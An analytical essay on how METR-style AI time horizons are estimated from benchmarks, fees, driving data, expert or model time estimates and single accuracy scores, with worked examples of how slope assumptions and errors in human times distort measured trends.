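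METR tested the idea on CG-Bench, whose annotators marked the segments that each question depends on. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.87 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +0.3, which includes zero. Even at the lower end of that interval, footage 32 times as long would lower the success rate by only about ten points.

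*CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% when given only the relevant clips and 33.4% when given whole videos, which average 27 minutes. METR's run scored 48.7%, so it probably used the clips. If so, METR's result shows that longer clips are hardly harder than shorter ones once someone has cut them from the videos, but it doesn't measure how hard the clips are to find.

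The model's score drops by 15 points when it has to find the marked segments itself, but much of this drop may come from how few frames it was given. Chen and colleagues gave it 128 frames from each full video, or about one every 13 seconds. The marked segments last 19 seconds on average, so a typical segment appears in only one or two frames. People who saw only 128 frames scored 60%, compared with 90% for people who watched the full video. A model's low score under these conditions may therefore reflect missing frames rather than an inability to handle a long task.

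Results on two other benchmarks are consistent with METR's. METR reports that video length barely affects success on LVBench, but *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) gives the average length of LVBench's 103 videos as 68 minutes, and most are longer than an hour, so the lengths vary too little to test this well. LongVideoBench is a better test because its videos range from eight seconds to an hour. GPT-4o's score drops only 10% from the shortest group to the longest. Models usually do worse on videos of eight to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds, whereas estimating a time horizon from video length requires scores to fall as videos get longer.

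#### Why more footage need not mean more work

METR's explanation is that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the video's length. Tasks that need more steps are harder. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 10-step task 35% of the time and a 20-step task 12% of the time. But a question about a video might need the same three steps whether the video lasts ten minutes or an hour: find the moment when a man is injured, find the moment when he reappears, and connect the two.

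This seems right for most questions in these benchmarks, but some take more steps when the video is longer, such as counting every goal in a football match. *Video-MME* also has a larger share of reasoning questions for long videos, which suggests that the number of steps grows somewhat with video length, though far more slowly than the footage.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is compatible with METR's account but does not really test it. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* claims that its method works well with the same settings on both Video-MME's short videos and LVBench's hour-long ones, but the two benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their video lengths. *From Content to Knowledge* (2026) reports strong results on LongVideoBench but covers only its longest group, videos of 15 minutes to an hour, so the results cannot show how much length matters.

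*WorldMM* (2025) groups LVBench's questions more usefully, by whether they need less than 30 seconds of footage, up to five minutes, or more. Comparing scores across these groups would vary the amount of relevant footage while keeping video length roughly constant, but it would still not measure human time. METR suggests that the time people take to answer might predict difficulty better than video length, but it could not find data on those times.

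### Freelance fees

A task's price looks more promising than a video's length for estimating human time, because clients pay for work. If every programmer earned $100 an hour, a $400 job would take four hours. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, has a price for every task, but METR found no significant correlation between price range and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, since the skills involved seem close to those in its own software suite.

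Part of the reason may be that a fee depends on the hourly rate as well as the hours worked, and rates vary. A client may pay more because a fault is costing sales, because the job needs a rare skill, or because nobody accepted the first offer. A one-line repair to a payment page can be worth more than a week of tidying up old code. Clients also usually set a fixed price before anyone knows how long the work will take.

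Variation in rates weakens the link between price and success even when longer jobs really are harder. Write the fee as hours times rate, so that

log₂(fee) = log₂(hours) + log₂(rate)

If hours and rates vary independently, a model's slope against the fee is roughly its slope against hours multiplied by the share of the variance in log₂(fee) that comes from hours. If hours and rates contribute equally to that variance, a slope of 0.6 against hours would become about 0.3 against the fee. A real relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a modest sample, so o1's result doesn't prove that difficulty is unrelated to human time on these jobs.

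The fee is a poor basis for a horizon. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" for SWE-Lancer and suggests reporting the share of the total money a model earns or the share of jobs it completes. Fees would be more useful if the benchmark included invoices for hourly work, since dividing an invoice by the hourly rate gives the hours billed.

### Miles between interventions

Driving is the one case here where the length of the activity and the human time are nearly the same, because a person has to drive the whole route and takes about as long as a self-driving car. METR used crowdsourced data on the average distance Tesla's driver-assistance software covers between disengagements, when the human driver takes over or the system switches off. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task.

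METR converted miles to minutes by assuming that half the distance was driven in cities at 30 mph and half on highways at 60 mph. If a version of the software averages 60 miles between disengagements, the 30 city miles take an hour and the 30 highway miles take half an hour, so the average time between disengagements is 90 minutes.

This average is longer than the 50% horizon. Call the average k and suppose that the failure rate is constant, so that the chance of a disengagement in any short interval of Δ minutes is Δ/k, no matter how long the car has been driving. A drive of t minutes contains t/Δ such intervals, and the chance of getting through all of them is

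(1 − Δ/k)^(t/Δ)

As Δ shrinks, this approaches e^(−t/k). Setting it equal to one half gives

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

The horizon in the example is therefore 62 minutes. Most stretches between disengagements are shorter than the average, because a few very long ones raise the average.

A constant failure rate also determines the shape of the success curve, so METR did not need to assume a slope. The car completes a quarter of the drives that are twice as long as its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth for models on METR's software suite.

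Failures cluster at awkward junctions and in bad weather. Suppose that half of all driving time is on easy roads, where the system disengages once every ten hours, and half is on hard roads, where it disengages once an hour. The overall average is 1.8 hours between disengagements, from which the ln 2 formula gives a horizon of 76 minutes. If each drive stays on one kind of road, however, half of all drives lasting about 108 minutes succeed, so the formula underestimates the horizon in this case.

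METR notes that people may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would remove the hardest roads from the data and push the estimate up. Drivers also differ in how readily they take over, so a disengagement may reflect a nervous driver more than a failure of the car. METR considers it a bigger problem that Tesla may not represent the state of the art, since Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead but does not publish the figures needed for the calculation.

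## Estimating human time by asking experts or language models

When no timing, recording or invoice shows how long a task took, researchers can ask an expert to estimate it. This takes minutes instead of hours or days, and it works even for tasks that nobody has attempted. But the estimate depends heavily on whom the expert imagines doing the work. One repair to METR's code took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes, so an expert asked only "how long would this take?" has to decide which kind of worker to assume.

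The estimate also depends on what the expert has seen. If they read only the bug report, they have to guess at the cause. An expert who has seen the fix can easily forget how long it takes to find the lines that need changing, since the fix may be only two lines long.

### Bugs and science questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects such as matplotlib, a plotting library. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

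To calculate a time horizon from these labels, researchers have to choose a typical time for each range. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the second range is 30 minutes and the middle of the third is two hours. The first range has no lower limit, so its typical time is more of a guess. A model that progresses from the first range to the second gains two doublings if that guess is seven and a half minutes, but 2.9 if it is four minutes.

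For GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, METR averaged two experts' time estimates for each question. Averaging reduces random error, but not errors that both experts share. For example, two chemists who know a reaction by heart may both estimate three minutes for a question that would take a chemist from another branch of the field an hour.

### Checking the annotations against timed contractors

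METR had timed its own contractors on some SWE-bench Verified problems, so it could compare the annotations with measured times. Kwa and colleagues found that annotators underestimated how long the contractors took, most of all on the easiest problems. Like planning time missing from recordings, this error exaggerates how many times longer hard problems take than easy ones, which makes progress look faster than it is.

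With models from 2024, the time horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's own suite and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotations may explain the difference.

Over a full year, a 143-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 6, and a 70-day doubling time multiplies it by 37. If the annotations explain the whole difference, annotators must have underestimated the problems that models could solve at the start of the year by about six times as much as the problems they could solve at the end. That is a large error, but familiarity with the code could produce it. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to find their way around a project, whatever the problem:

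| Problem | Engineer who knows the code | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 min | 1 h 5 min |
| Hard | 4 h | 5 h |
| Doublings from easy to hard | 5.6 | 2.2 |

The engineer's times make the same progress look two and a half times as fast, which is more than enough to account for the gap between 70 and 143 days. But the actual time needed to learn a codebase surely varies from problem to problem, and the gap could have other explanations. For instance, SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, so newer models may have seen more of them in training.

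In the table, the ratio between newcomers' times and annotators' times falls from 13 for the easy problem to 1.25 for the hard one, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant ratio would be.

### Judged times in METR's suite

METR's software suite, the usual point of comparison, also relies on judgement. In the 2025 version, 21 tasks, or about one in eight, had estimated times. These estimates matter more for the best recent models because they are concentrated among the longest tasks. Six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in that version (43%) had timed baselines. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, five of 31 such tasks (16%) had them.

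When METR lacks reliable human times, it uses either expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions properly. The test times are at least measured while a person does the work, but the tester is looking for faults rather than trying to finish quickly, and may already know how the task works.

The tasks without measured times are unlikely to be a random selection, because long tasks are expensive to time and people often fail them. If three people each give up after 10 hours, an expert still has to guess whether success would have taken 12 hours or 50.

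METR revises these figures over time. In the January 2026 update, it changed the human time of 26 tasks, about one in six of those it kept from the older suite. It also changed the definitions of 13 of these tasks, so their old times were not necessarily wrong. For the other 13, it revised only the time.

An error shared by all the estimates would distort current horizons by almost the same proportion. Suppose experts expect long projects to go more slowly than they do, and so overestimate the time for every task longer than eight hours by 50%. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours would then have a true horizon of about eight hours. Rerunning the model, or adding tasks whose times were estimated the same way, would not reveal the error.

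Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times than measured ones, and that she doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. The 95% confidence interval for that horizon already runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and much of its width is due to how few of the tasks are difficult for the model.

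*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, reports that the usual confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation tested.

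Judgement matters even more for the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. To estimate how long this task takes a person, an expert first has to decide what counts as a useful design. A rough proposal might take an afternoon, while one that METR would adopt might take months. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in a separate appendix.

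Experts also need a rule for what counts as one task, because the total hours don't show whether the work could be split among several people. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one problem. It reserves long durations for work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

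### Language models as estimators

A language model can produce thousands of time estimates for the price of a few expert ones. It needs the same instructions as an expert, including whether to assume that the person doing the task is a newcomer. Both have difficulty estimating time spent on work that isn't visible in the finished result.

METR used both experts and a language model to estimate human time in a project comparing the cost of human and AI research, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The project used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. To estimate the human work behind these improvements, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the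 effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

The agreement is encouraging, but METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A record of successful improvements doesn't show those hours, so the model had to infer them. The two contributors had to remember their own hours and perhaps guess other people's.

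The estimate also implies a lot of unseen work. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, the whole speedrun would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly 70 hours for each recorded step. The early gains were presumably easier, so the true total may be much lower.

Estimates that are right on average would not be enough for a time horizon, which requires a time for each task. Suppose two tasks really take 15 minutes and 16 hours, and a model estimates 30 minutes and eight hours. It ranks them correctly, and the geometric mean of its estimates, two hours, is right, but the estimates are only four doublings apart instead of six. Using them would make the slope 1.5 times too steep and the doubling time 1.5 times too long.

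This is the opposite of the error in the SWE-bench annotations, which stretched the scale. Cautious estimators, whether people or language models, tend to compress it by avoiding extreme answers. To detect either error, researchers need to check whether estimates rise as fast as measured times, using tasks with known times at both ends of the range. A high correlation doesn't rule out either error, because the correlation in the example is perfect.

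### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Estimated times make it possible to calculate horizons for work that nobody designed as a test. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

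These two groups are just enough to fit the curve used for METR's suite. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the odds of failure were 54 to 46 in the first group and 65 to 35 in the second, so they grew by a factor of 1.58. The slope β is the natural logarithm of this factor, 0.46. The horizon h is then the length at which the curve reaches 50%:

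log₂ h = log₂ 2.83 + ln(0.46/0.54)/0.46

The last term is −0.35, so h is 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives a steeper slope and a much shorter horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 h | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 h | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

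On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and cancelled most of the gain at 80%.

The 80% horizons deserve little weight because they are less than an eighth as long as the tasks in the shorter of the two groups. If the agents' October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes.

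You would expect a flat curve when tasks differ in kind as well as length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for its inference and serving systems (the software that runs finished models). Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon on one kind of work and a 30-minute horizon on another, with a steep slope of β = 1 on each. If half of all tasks are of each kind, it completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 39% of four-hour tasks. The slope for all tasks combined is then 0.45, less than half the slope for either kind.

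Human time can also be hard to define for monitoring work outside a test. A training run may last a week, while the person in charge spends a total of two hours checking a few charts each morning and intervening twice. The human time could be those two hours or the full week for which the person is responsible. Under either definition, an agent that watches the run continuously works somewhat differently from the person.

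#### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such data show how misleading METR's chart is about real work. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, while extrapolating METR's trend gives one 33 times as long. For similar data that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, he estimates about nine minutes, and the extrapolated horizon is 41 times as long. He adds that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

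Naam adjusted his figure for OpenAI upward to account for agent failures that ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks or broken tools may have caused. He reports that the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

Naam compares an estimate with a projection. METR had not measured the newest models, so he projected their time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. He used a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. This rule comes from older models, and an error of two doublings would change the gap fourfold. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than a model from early 2026, so the like-for-like gap should be larger.

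Familiarity probably explains a good part of the gap. Naam accepts that a specialist may need only a tenth of the time METR records for a generally skilled programmer, but objects that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. METR's contractors, though, took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who know its systems well, a factor of 18 would leave less than a twofold gap to explain, and a factor of five would leave almost a sevenfold one.

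The two kinds of horizon are easier to reconcile at 50% success. Multiplying 2 hours 13 minutes by five to 18 gives 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The right factor for OpenAI's longer tasks may be well below 18, or even below five, because the contractors probably spent most of their extra time learning the code. That adds proportionally more time to a five-minute repair than to a project of several hours.

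Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it would at 50%. A tool that fails half the time needs constant checking, so 80% is reasonable for someone who wants to know what agents can do without close supervision, but it is a poor choice for judging whether METR's human times are wrong because it mixes errors in the times with differences in slope. Still, some of the remaining gap is probably real. Naam points out that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much research can't be marked that way.

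### When users choose the tasks

Data from ordinary use have a further problem because users choose which tasks to give the model. For example, Anthropic derives horizons from usage data in its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, with Claude estimating from its conversations how long users' tasks would take a person. Even if every estimate were correct, these horizons would describe the tasks people bring to Claude, which may differ a lot from the full range of tasks they have.

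Consider a model with a true horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, which completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Suppose users learn what it is bad at and hold back a quarter of their one-hour tasks and half of their eight-hour tasks, all of which the model would have failed. The recorded success rates rise to 67% and 28%, and a curve through these points gives a horizon of 2.4 hours, even though the true horizon is still one hour.

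Users can also distort the figures in the other direction. A programmer may do easy jobs herself because describing them takes longer than doing them, and give the model only the difficult ones. Someone who has learned that a model does badly on large projects may divide an eight-hour project into ten small requests. The records then contain ten short successes and no long task, although the person did the hardest part by deciding how to divide the project. If the person instead corrects the model as it works, one long conversation may count as a success that the model could not have achieved alone.

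These habits change as models improve, so they also affect the growth rate. Suppose the model in the example improves until its true horizon is two hours, and its users come to trust it enough to give it every task. The recorded horizon falls from 2.4 hours to two, even though the true horizon has doubled.

Researchers at AI companies are changing how they use agents fast enough to affect measured success rates. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, more than double the previous month's level. Researchers who double their use of agents probably give them a different mix of tasks. If the new tasks are vaguer or harder but have the same estimated length, the success rate will understate the agents' progress. If each task counts equally, the results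 will also increasingly reflect the heaviest users, who may be better at choosing suitable tasks or more willing to let agents fail.

A company could remove much of this distortion by drawing tasks at random from its planned work, before anyone decides who should do them, and giving them all to an agent. It would have to pay for many failures that its staff could have predicted. It could also time people on some of the same tasks to check how accurate the estimated times are.

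## Recovering a horizon from a single accuracy score

Estimated human times fill only one of the two gaps in public benchmarks. The other is that most leaderboards give only one percentage per model, and the same percentage can be impressive on one set of tasks and poor on another. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, compares this to a mathematics exam, where the share of correct answers is a poor measure of ability unless you know how hard the questions were. With a human time for every task, researchers can estimate the horizon that would produce a model's score.

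Unfortunately, many horizons fit the same score. Take a benchmark with equal numbers of 8-minute, 20-minute and 40-minute tasks, which are the typical times METR assumed for LiveCodeBench, and a model that scores 80%. The model's horizon could be 51 minutes, if its success falls steeply with task length, or eight hours, if length hardly matters:

| Slope β | Horizon | Success at 8 min | Success at 20 min | Success at 40 min | Overall score |
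|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 8 h | 86% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 h 43 min | 90% | 81% | 69% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 51 min | 96% | 83% | 60% | 80% |

Separate scores for the easy and hard problems would determine β, which the overall score cannot do however precise it is. If the model solves 96% of the 8-minute problems and 60% of the 40-minute ones, its log-odds of success fall from 3.18 to 0.41 over 2.3 doublings of length, so β is about 1.2.

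### Assuming a slope and searching for the horizon

METR gets round the problem by assuming a β of about 0.6, the average on its software suite, for every model and solving for the horizon. For a task with human time t, the predicted success rate is

p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance rate, the accuracy that guessing alone would give. METR set it to zero for free-form questions and to 1/n for multiple-choice questions with n options. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000.

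A longer horizon raises the predicted success rate on every task, so the average prediction rises steadily with h and equals the model's score at only one value. METR finds that value by binary search, which works like this:

1. Choose a lower limit for h at which the average prediction is below the score, and an upper limit at which it is above.
2. Take the geometric mean of the two limits and calculate p for every task.
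3. If the average of these predictions is below the score, replace the lower limit with the new value. Otherwise, replace the upper limit.
4. Repeat until the limits are almost equal.

For the model that scores 80%, with β = 0.6, suppose the limits start at 1 and 10,000 minutes. Their geometric mean, 100 minutes, gives an average prediction of 79.6%, so the lower limit becomes 100. The next geometric mean, 1,000 minutes, gives 96.5%, so the upper limit becomes 1,000. After ten steps the limits are within 1% of each other, at about 103 minutes.

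The search has no solution for a model that scores 100%, because every finite horizon implies some failures. It also has none for a model that scores at or below the chance rate.

#### What task-level results would add

Working from the overall score wastes less information than you might expect. Suppose that β is known and guessing never helps. Let y be 1 for each task the model completes and 0 for each task it fails. The horizon that makes the observed results most probable is the one that satisfies

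β Σ(y − p) = 0

where the sum runs over all tasks. In other words, the predicted number of successes must equal the actual number, which is exactly the condition METR's search meets. With a fixed slope, a full maximum-likelihood fit to the task-level results would therefore give the same horizon as the overall score. Researchers need the task-level results to estimate the slope, and to check that the model's failures really are concentrated among the longer tasks.

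Using the same slope for every model is also reasonable, at least on METR's suite. METR tested several kinds of curve by fitting each one with a family of tasks left out and predicting the model's results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on a wider set of tests, where the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

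Fitting a separate slope for each model can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier. This can't happen with a fixed slope, because an extra success always lengthens the horizon. METR's figures also imply that a shared slope would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over eight hours.

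#### Why 0.6 may not transfer

The weak step is using a slope β from METR's suite on a benchmark with quite different tasks, because β depends on the tasks as well as the models. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for a model, and averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall more gradually with task length. For example, if the slope is 1.2 when human time measures difficulty perfectly, the slope of the average success rate drops to about 0.7 when difficulty among tasks of the same human time varies with a standard deviation of two doublings.

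Errors in human times flatten the curve in the same way. In a discussion below *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's staff explain that their slopes would be steeper without the noise in the time estimates and the variation in difficulty. METR's 0.6 therefore partly reflects how varied its tasks are and how accurately it timed them. A benchmark with very similar problems may need a higher value, and one with careless time estimates may need a lower one.

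Even on METR's suite, the slope of 0.6 is an average over a curve that is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and steeper elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's data would suggest a slope well below 0.6 for a benchmark of mostly ten-minute tasks, but the slope METR fitted on LiveCodeBench is much higher.

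### How a wrong slope changes the result

The table below gives the horizons for the same three task lengths at several scores, with no guessing.

| Score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 min | 6.7 min |
| 50% | 19 min | 19 min |
| 80% | 103 min | 51 min |
| 90% | 271 min | 86 min |

The slope hardly matters for a model that scores 50%, since its horizon is close to the middle of the task lengths whatever the slope. At 80%, the two slopes give horizons that differ by a factor of two, and at 90%, by a factor of three. No task in the benchmark takes longer than 40 minutes, so these longer horizons are extrapolations, and how far they extend depends on the assumed slope.

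The assumed slope also affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose the best score rises from 80% to 90% in six months. With β = 0.6, the horizon has doubled 1.4 times, or once every 4.3 months, but with β = 1.2 it has doubled only 0.75 times, or once every eight months. Assuming too low a slope also underestimates the horizons of weak models, as the first row shows, so it exaggerates progress at both ends of the scale.

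#### Tasks of a single length

The pattern is easiest to derive when all tasks take the same time, t. If guessing never helps, a model's score s is then

s = σ(β log₂(h/t))

Write logit(s) for the log-odds of success, ln(s/(1 − s)). Taking the logit of both sides and solving for h gives

h = t × 2^(logit(s)/β)

At a score of 50%, the logit is zero and the horizon equals t, so an error in the slope does no harm. The further the score is from 50%, the larger the error becomes. Suppose all tasks take 30 minutes and the true slope is 1.2, but researchers assume 0.6:

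| Score | True horizon | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 min | 30 min |
| 70% | 49 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 90% | 1 h 47 min | 6 h 20 min |
| 99% | 7 h | 101 h |

If the assumed slope is half the true slope, the estimated ratio of horizon to task length is the square of the true ratio. A model whose true horizon is 14 times the task length therefore gets an estimate about 200 times the task length.

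When a model's score rises from s₁ to s₂, its estimated horizon doubles

(logit(s₂) − logit(s₁))/β

times. The apparent growth rate is therefore inversely proportional to the assumed slope, and t has dropped out altogether. If the 30-minute tasks really take an hour, every horizon is wrong by a factor of two but the growth rate is right. If the slope is wrong by a factor of two, so is the growth rate, however carefully someone timed the tasks.

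These formulas also show why horizons become unreliable as models approach a perfect score. With β = 0.6 and a benchmark of 100 tasks, solving one more task lengthens the horizon by 5% when the score rises from 50% to 51%, but more than doubles it when the score rises from 98% to 99%.

#### Guessing and faulty questions

The chance rate matters most for weak models. If every question has the same chance rate, the formula is equivalent to replacing the score s with

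(s − c)/(1 − c)

which is the share of questions the model would answer correctly without guessing. On a test with four options per question, a score of 70% becomes 60% and a score of 40% becomes 20%. If each question takes a person 30 minutes and β is 0.6, the adjustment shortens the stronger model's horizon from 80 minutes to 48, but the weaker model's from 19 minutes to six. Leaving it out would make progress look slower, because it would give early models credit for lucky guesses.

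With the adjustment, however, horizons calculated from scores close to the chance rate are mostly noise. On a test with 200 such questions, a score of 28% gives a horizon of 46 seconds and a score of 26% gives 12 seconds. The two scores differ by four questions, and luck alone typically moves a score by about six. Early models with scores like these should have little influence on a trend line.

The formula has no corresponding adjustment for a maximum score below 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 95%, and METR's formula treats the lost points as failures caused by task length. A model that scores 90% on 30-minute tasks with free-form answers has a horizon of a little over six hours if the answer keys are right, and about 14 hours if the highest possible score is 95%. METR lists faulty labels as one possible explanation for the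 unusually flat slope of OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA Diamond. In its 2026 work on its own task suite, METR tried a ceiling of 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks.

### When the slope hardly matters

The opposite case is a benchmark whose tasks spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from very short to very long. If the shortest takes a, the longest takes b and guessing never helps, the horizon is roughly

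h ≈ a × (b/a)^s

A model that scores 75% has a horizon three quarters of the way up the logarithmic scale. If a model completed every task shorter than its horizon and failed every longer one, its score would be the share of tasks below the horizon. A real model fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones, but these exceptions cancel out because the logistic curve is symmetrical. A flatter curve produces more exceptions of both kinds but leaves the score almost unchanged.

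For example, suppose the tasks range from one second to about 18 hours, which is 16 doublings and similar to the range of METR's suite. A score of 75% corresponds to a horizon 12 doublings above one second, or 68 minutes. An exact calculation gives 76 minutes with β = 0.6 and 69 minutes with β = 1.2, so doubling the slope changes the horizon by about 10%. In the earlier example with three task lengths, doubling the slope halved the horizon of a model that scored 80%.

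The cancellation requires tasks much longer and much shorter than the horizon. At a score of 95%, the same benchmark gives a horizon of 32 hours with β = 0.6 and 14 hours with β = 1.2, because it has too few tasks longer than the horizon for the model to succeed on. METR has seen a similar problem with the strongest models it has tested, whose horizons depend more on the choice of curve as they approach the length of the suite's longest tasks.

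On a benchmark with a wide range of task lengths, the growth rate depends on the human times rather than the slope. If the longest task is 16 doublings longer than the shortest, each doubling of the horizon requires a gain of about six percentage points. If the tasks were timed more accurately and turned out to span only eight doublings, the same gains would count for half as much progress. Most public benchmarks are neither very narrow nor very wide, so errors in both the slope and the human times affect them. METR's estimated times span just over four doublings for LiveCodeBench and between five and six for AIME.

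### METR's checks of the method

METR tested the single-score method on its own software suite, where better data were available. The horizons it calculated from overall success rates were always within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. METR attributes most of the difference to its original fit weighting tasks by family, since an overall success rate counts every task equally.

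This result is encouraging, but METR's suite is about the easiest test for the method. Its tasks range in length from one second to many hours, so the slope matters little for most models, and the assumed slope is the average on that same suite. The result is weak evidence that the method works on a benchmark with a narrow range of task lengths and an unknown slope.

LiveCodeBench is a harder test, since METR had separate scores for its easy, medium and hard problems and could compare the two methods on the same benchmark. The single-score method made horizons grow too fast. The true slope is much higher than 0.6, so the method made the same error as in the 30-minute example above: it gave OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score, a much longer horizon than earlier models, when its horizon was only somewhat longer.

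For AIME and GPQA, METR compared overall scores it collected online with question-by-question results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself. The two sets of scores cover different models and slightly different versions of the tests, so differences in the horizons may not come from the method. On AIME, the horizons approximated from overall scores grew faster, which METR attributes to missing scores for models from early 2024.

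The result for GPQA is harder to interpret. METR writes that the approximate horizons again grew faster, because the method ignores the best models' lower slopes on GPQA Diamond. But ignoring lower slopes should have the opposite effect. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions of equal length, its horizon is about ten times the question length with a true slope of 0.3, but only about three times with the assumed slope of 0.6. The method should therefore make the best models' horizons too short and growth too slow. METR then calls LiveCodeBench "the opposite" case but describes growth there as too fast as well, so it may have reversed the direction for GPQA by mistake. The difference in data could also explain a faster trend.

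### Whether accuracy alone produces the trend

In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous writer shash42 (2025) calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy on METR's tasks and the distribution of task lengths, assuming a logistic curve with a constant slope of 0.7. The calculation ignored which tasks each model had completed, so a model would get the same horizon even if it had reached its score by failing the short tasks and completing the long ones. The familiar exponential trend still appeared, which raises the question of what horizons add to a single accuracy score. shash42 suspected that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from the assumption of a logistic curve.

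The calculation in effect tests the single-score method independently, and the method passes. It works even when the pattern of successes is unknown because, once the slope is fixed, only the total number of successes affects the horizon. But this doesn't make the trend true by definition.

A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves would give the same trend, and demonstrated this with a deliberately crude straight-line fit. On this account, the horizon grows exponentially because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores have been rising at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter had estimated horizons using only tasks close to each candidate length, without assuming a particular curve for the whole range. This gave a similar overall trend with somewhat more uncertainty.

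Another commenter pointed out that when task lengths are evenly spread, you can skip the curve and look up the task length at the percentile given by the model's accuracy. This commenter thinks the logarithmic scale is the choice that deserves suspicion, because it automatically turns steady gains in accuracy into exponential gains in hours. According to a further comment, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. A chart of the raw scores would have made the year's progress look small.

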